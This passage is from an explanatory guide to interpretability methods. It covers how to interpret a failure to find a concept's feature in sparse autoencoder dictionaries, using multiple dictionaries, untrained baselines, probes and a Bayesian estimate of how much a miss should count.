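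A feature found by adding text about the concept to the dictionary's training data is weaker evidence that the concept is important to the model. With enough text about promises, a dictionary will probably learn features for them even if the model represents them only weakly, and some of those features may reflect the style of the added text.

### Using more dictionaries and groups of features

Trying several dictionaries helps when one missed the concept by chance or when the concept doesn't suit that type of autoencoder. Hindupur and colleagues warn that switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others, and their design found concepts that the standard types missed. Gemma Scope dictionaries are a poor choice for comparing seeds, because Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that the whole collection started from the same seed.

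Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Searching the whole pool is better for finding a missing concept, though, because its feature may be one that seldom recurs.

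Searching more features also turns up more false matches. In the study of bird photographs, the best match for a concept improved steadily as dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 features, even when the autoencoder was untrained. A match in a larger dictionary should therefore be accepted only if it is better than the best match in an untrained dictionary of the same size.

To find a concept that several features share, a researcher can train a small classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues keep adding features as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Some groups of features will fit by chance, so the final score should come from new texts.

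### Finding where the concept was lost

A probe, which is a small classifier, can help a researcher find out why no feature for the concept turned up. The researcher trains the probe to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, once on the model's original activations and once on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and then compares the results.

| Original activations | Reconstructions | A few features | Likely explanation |
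|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The concept is split, absorbed or built from several features |
| Works | Works | Fails | The information is spread over many features |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The dictionary lost the concept |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The concept is not linearly readable at this layer and token, or the texts are poor |

Only the third case calls for a new dictionary. In the fourth case, it is worth trying other layers and tokens, and asking the model questions that require the concept, before concluding anything about the model.

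A successful probe needs checking too, since it may detect only the word "promise", or information that the model doesn't use.

### How much a miss should count

How far a failed search should change someone's mind depends on how often the same search succeeds for concepts the model does represent. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent confident that the model represents promises, and that the search would return a convincing false find 5 percent of the time if it didn't. If the search finds 60 percent of comparable concepts, as it did with the boroughs, the probability after a miss is:

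(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.63

The model still probably represents promises. But if the search finds 95 percent of comparable concepts, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.17, and the miss is good evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

A researcher can estimate how often the search succeeds by running it for perhaps 20 concepts that the model can demonstrably use, such as apologies, threats, bets and invitations. These should be about as common and as broad as the missing concept, because a dictionary that has features for every large city may still have none for small towns. The estimate will be rough with so small a sample. If the search finds 12 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

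Without such a comparison, a researcher can report only that one search of one dictionary found nothing. To support a claim like "this model has no concept of being tested," the researcher needs to show that the search finds nearly every comparable concept, that a probe for the concept fails at several layers, and that the model can't answer questions about being tested.
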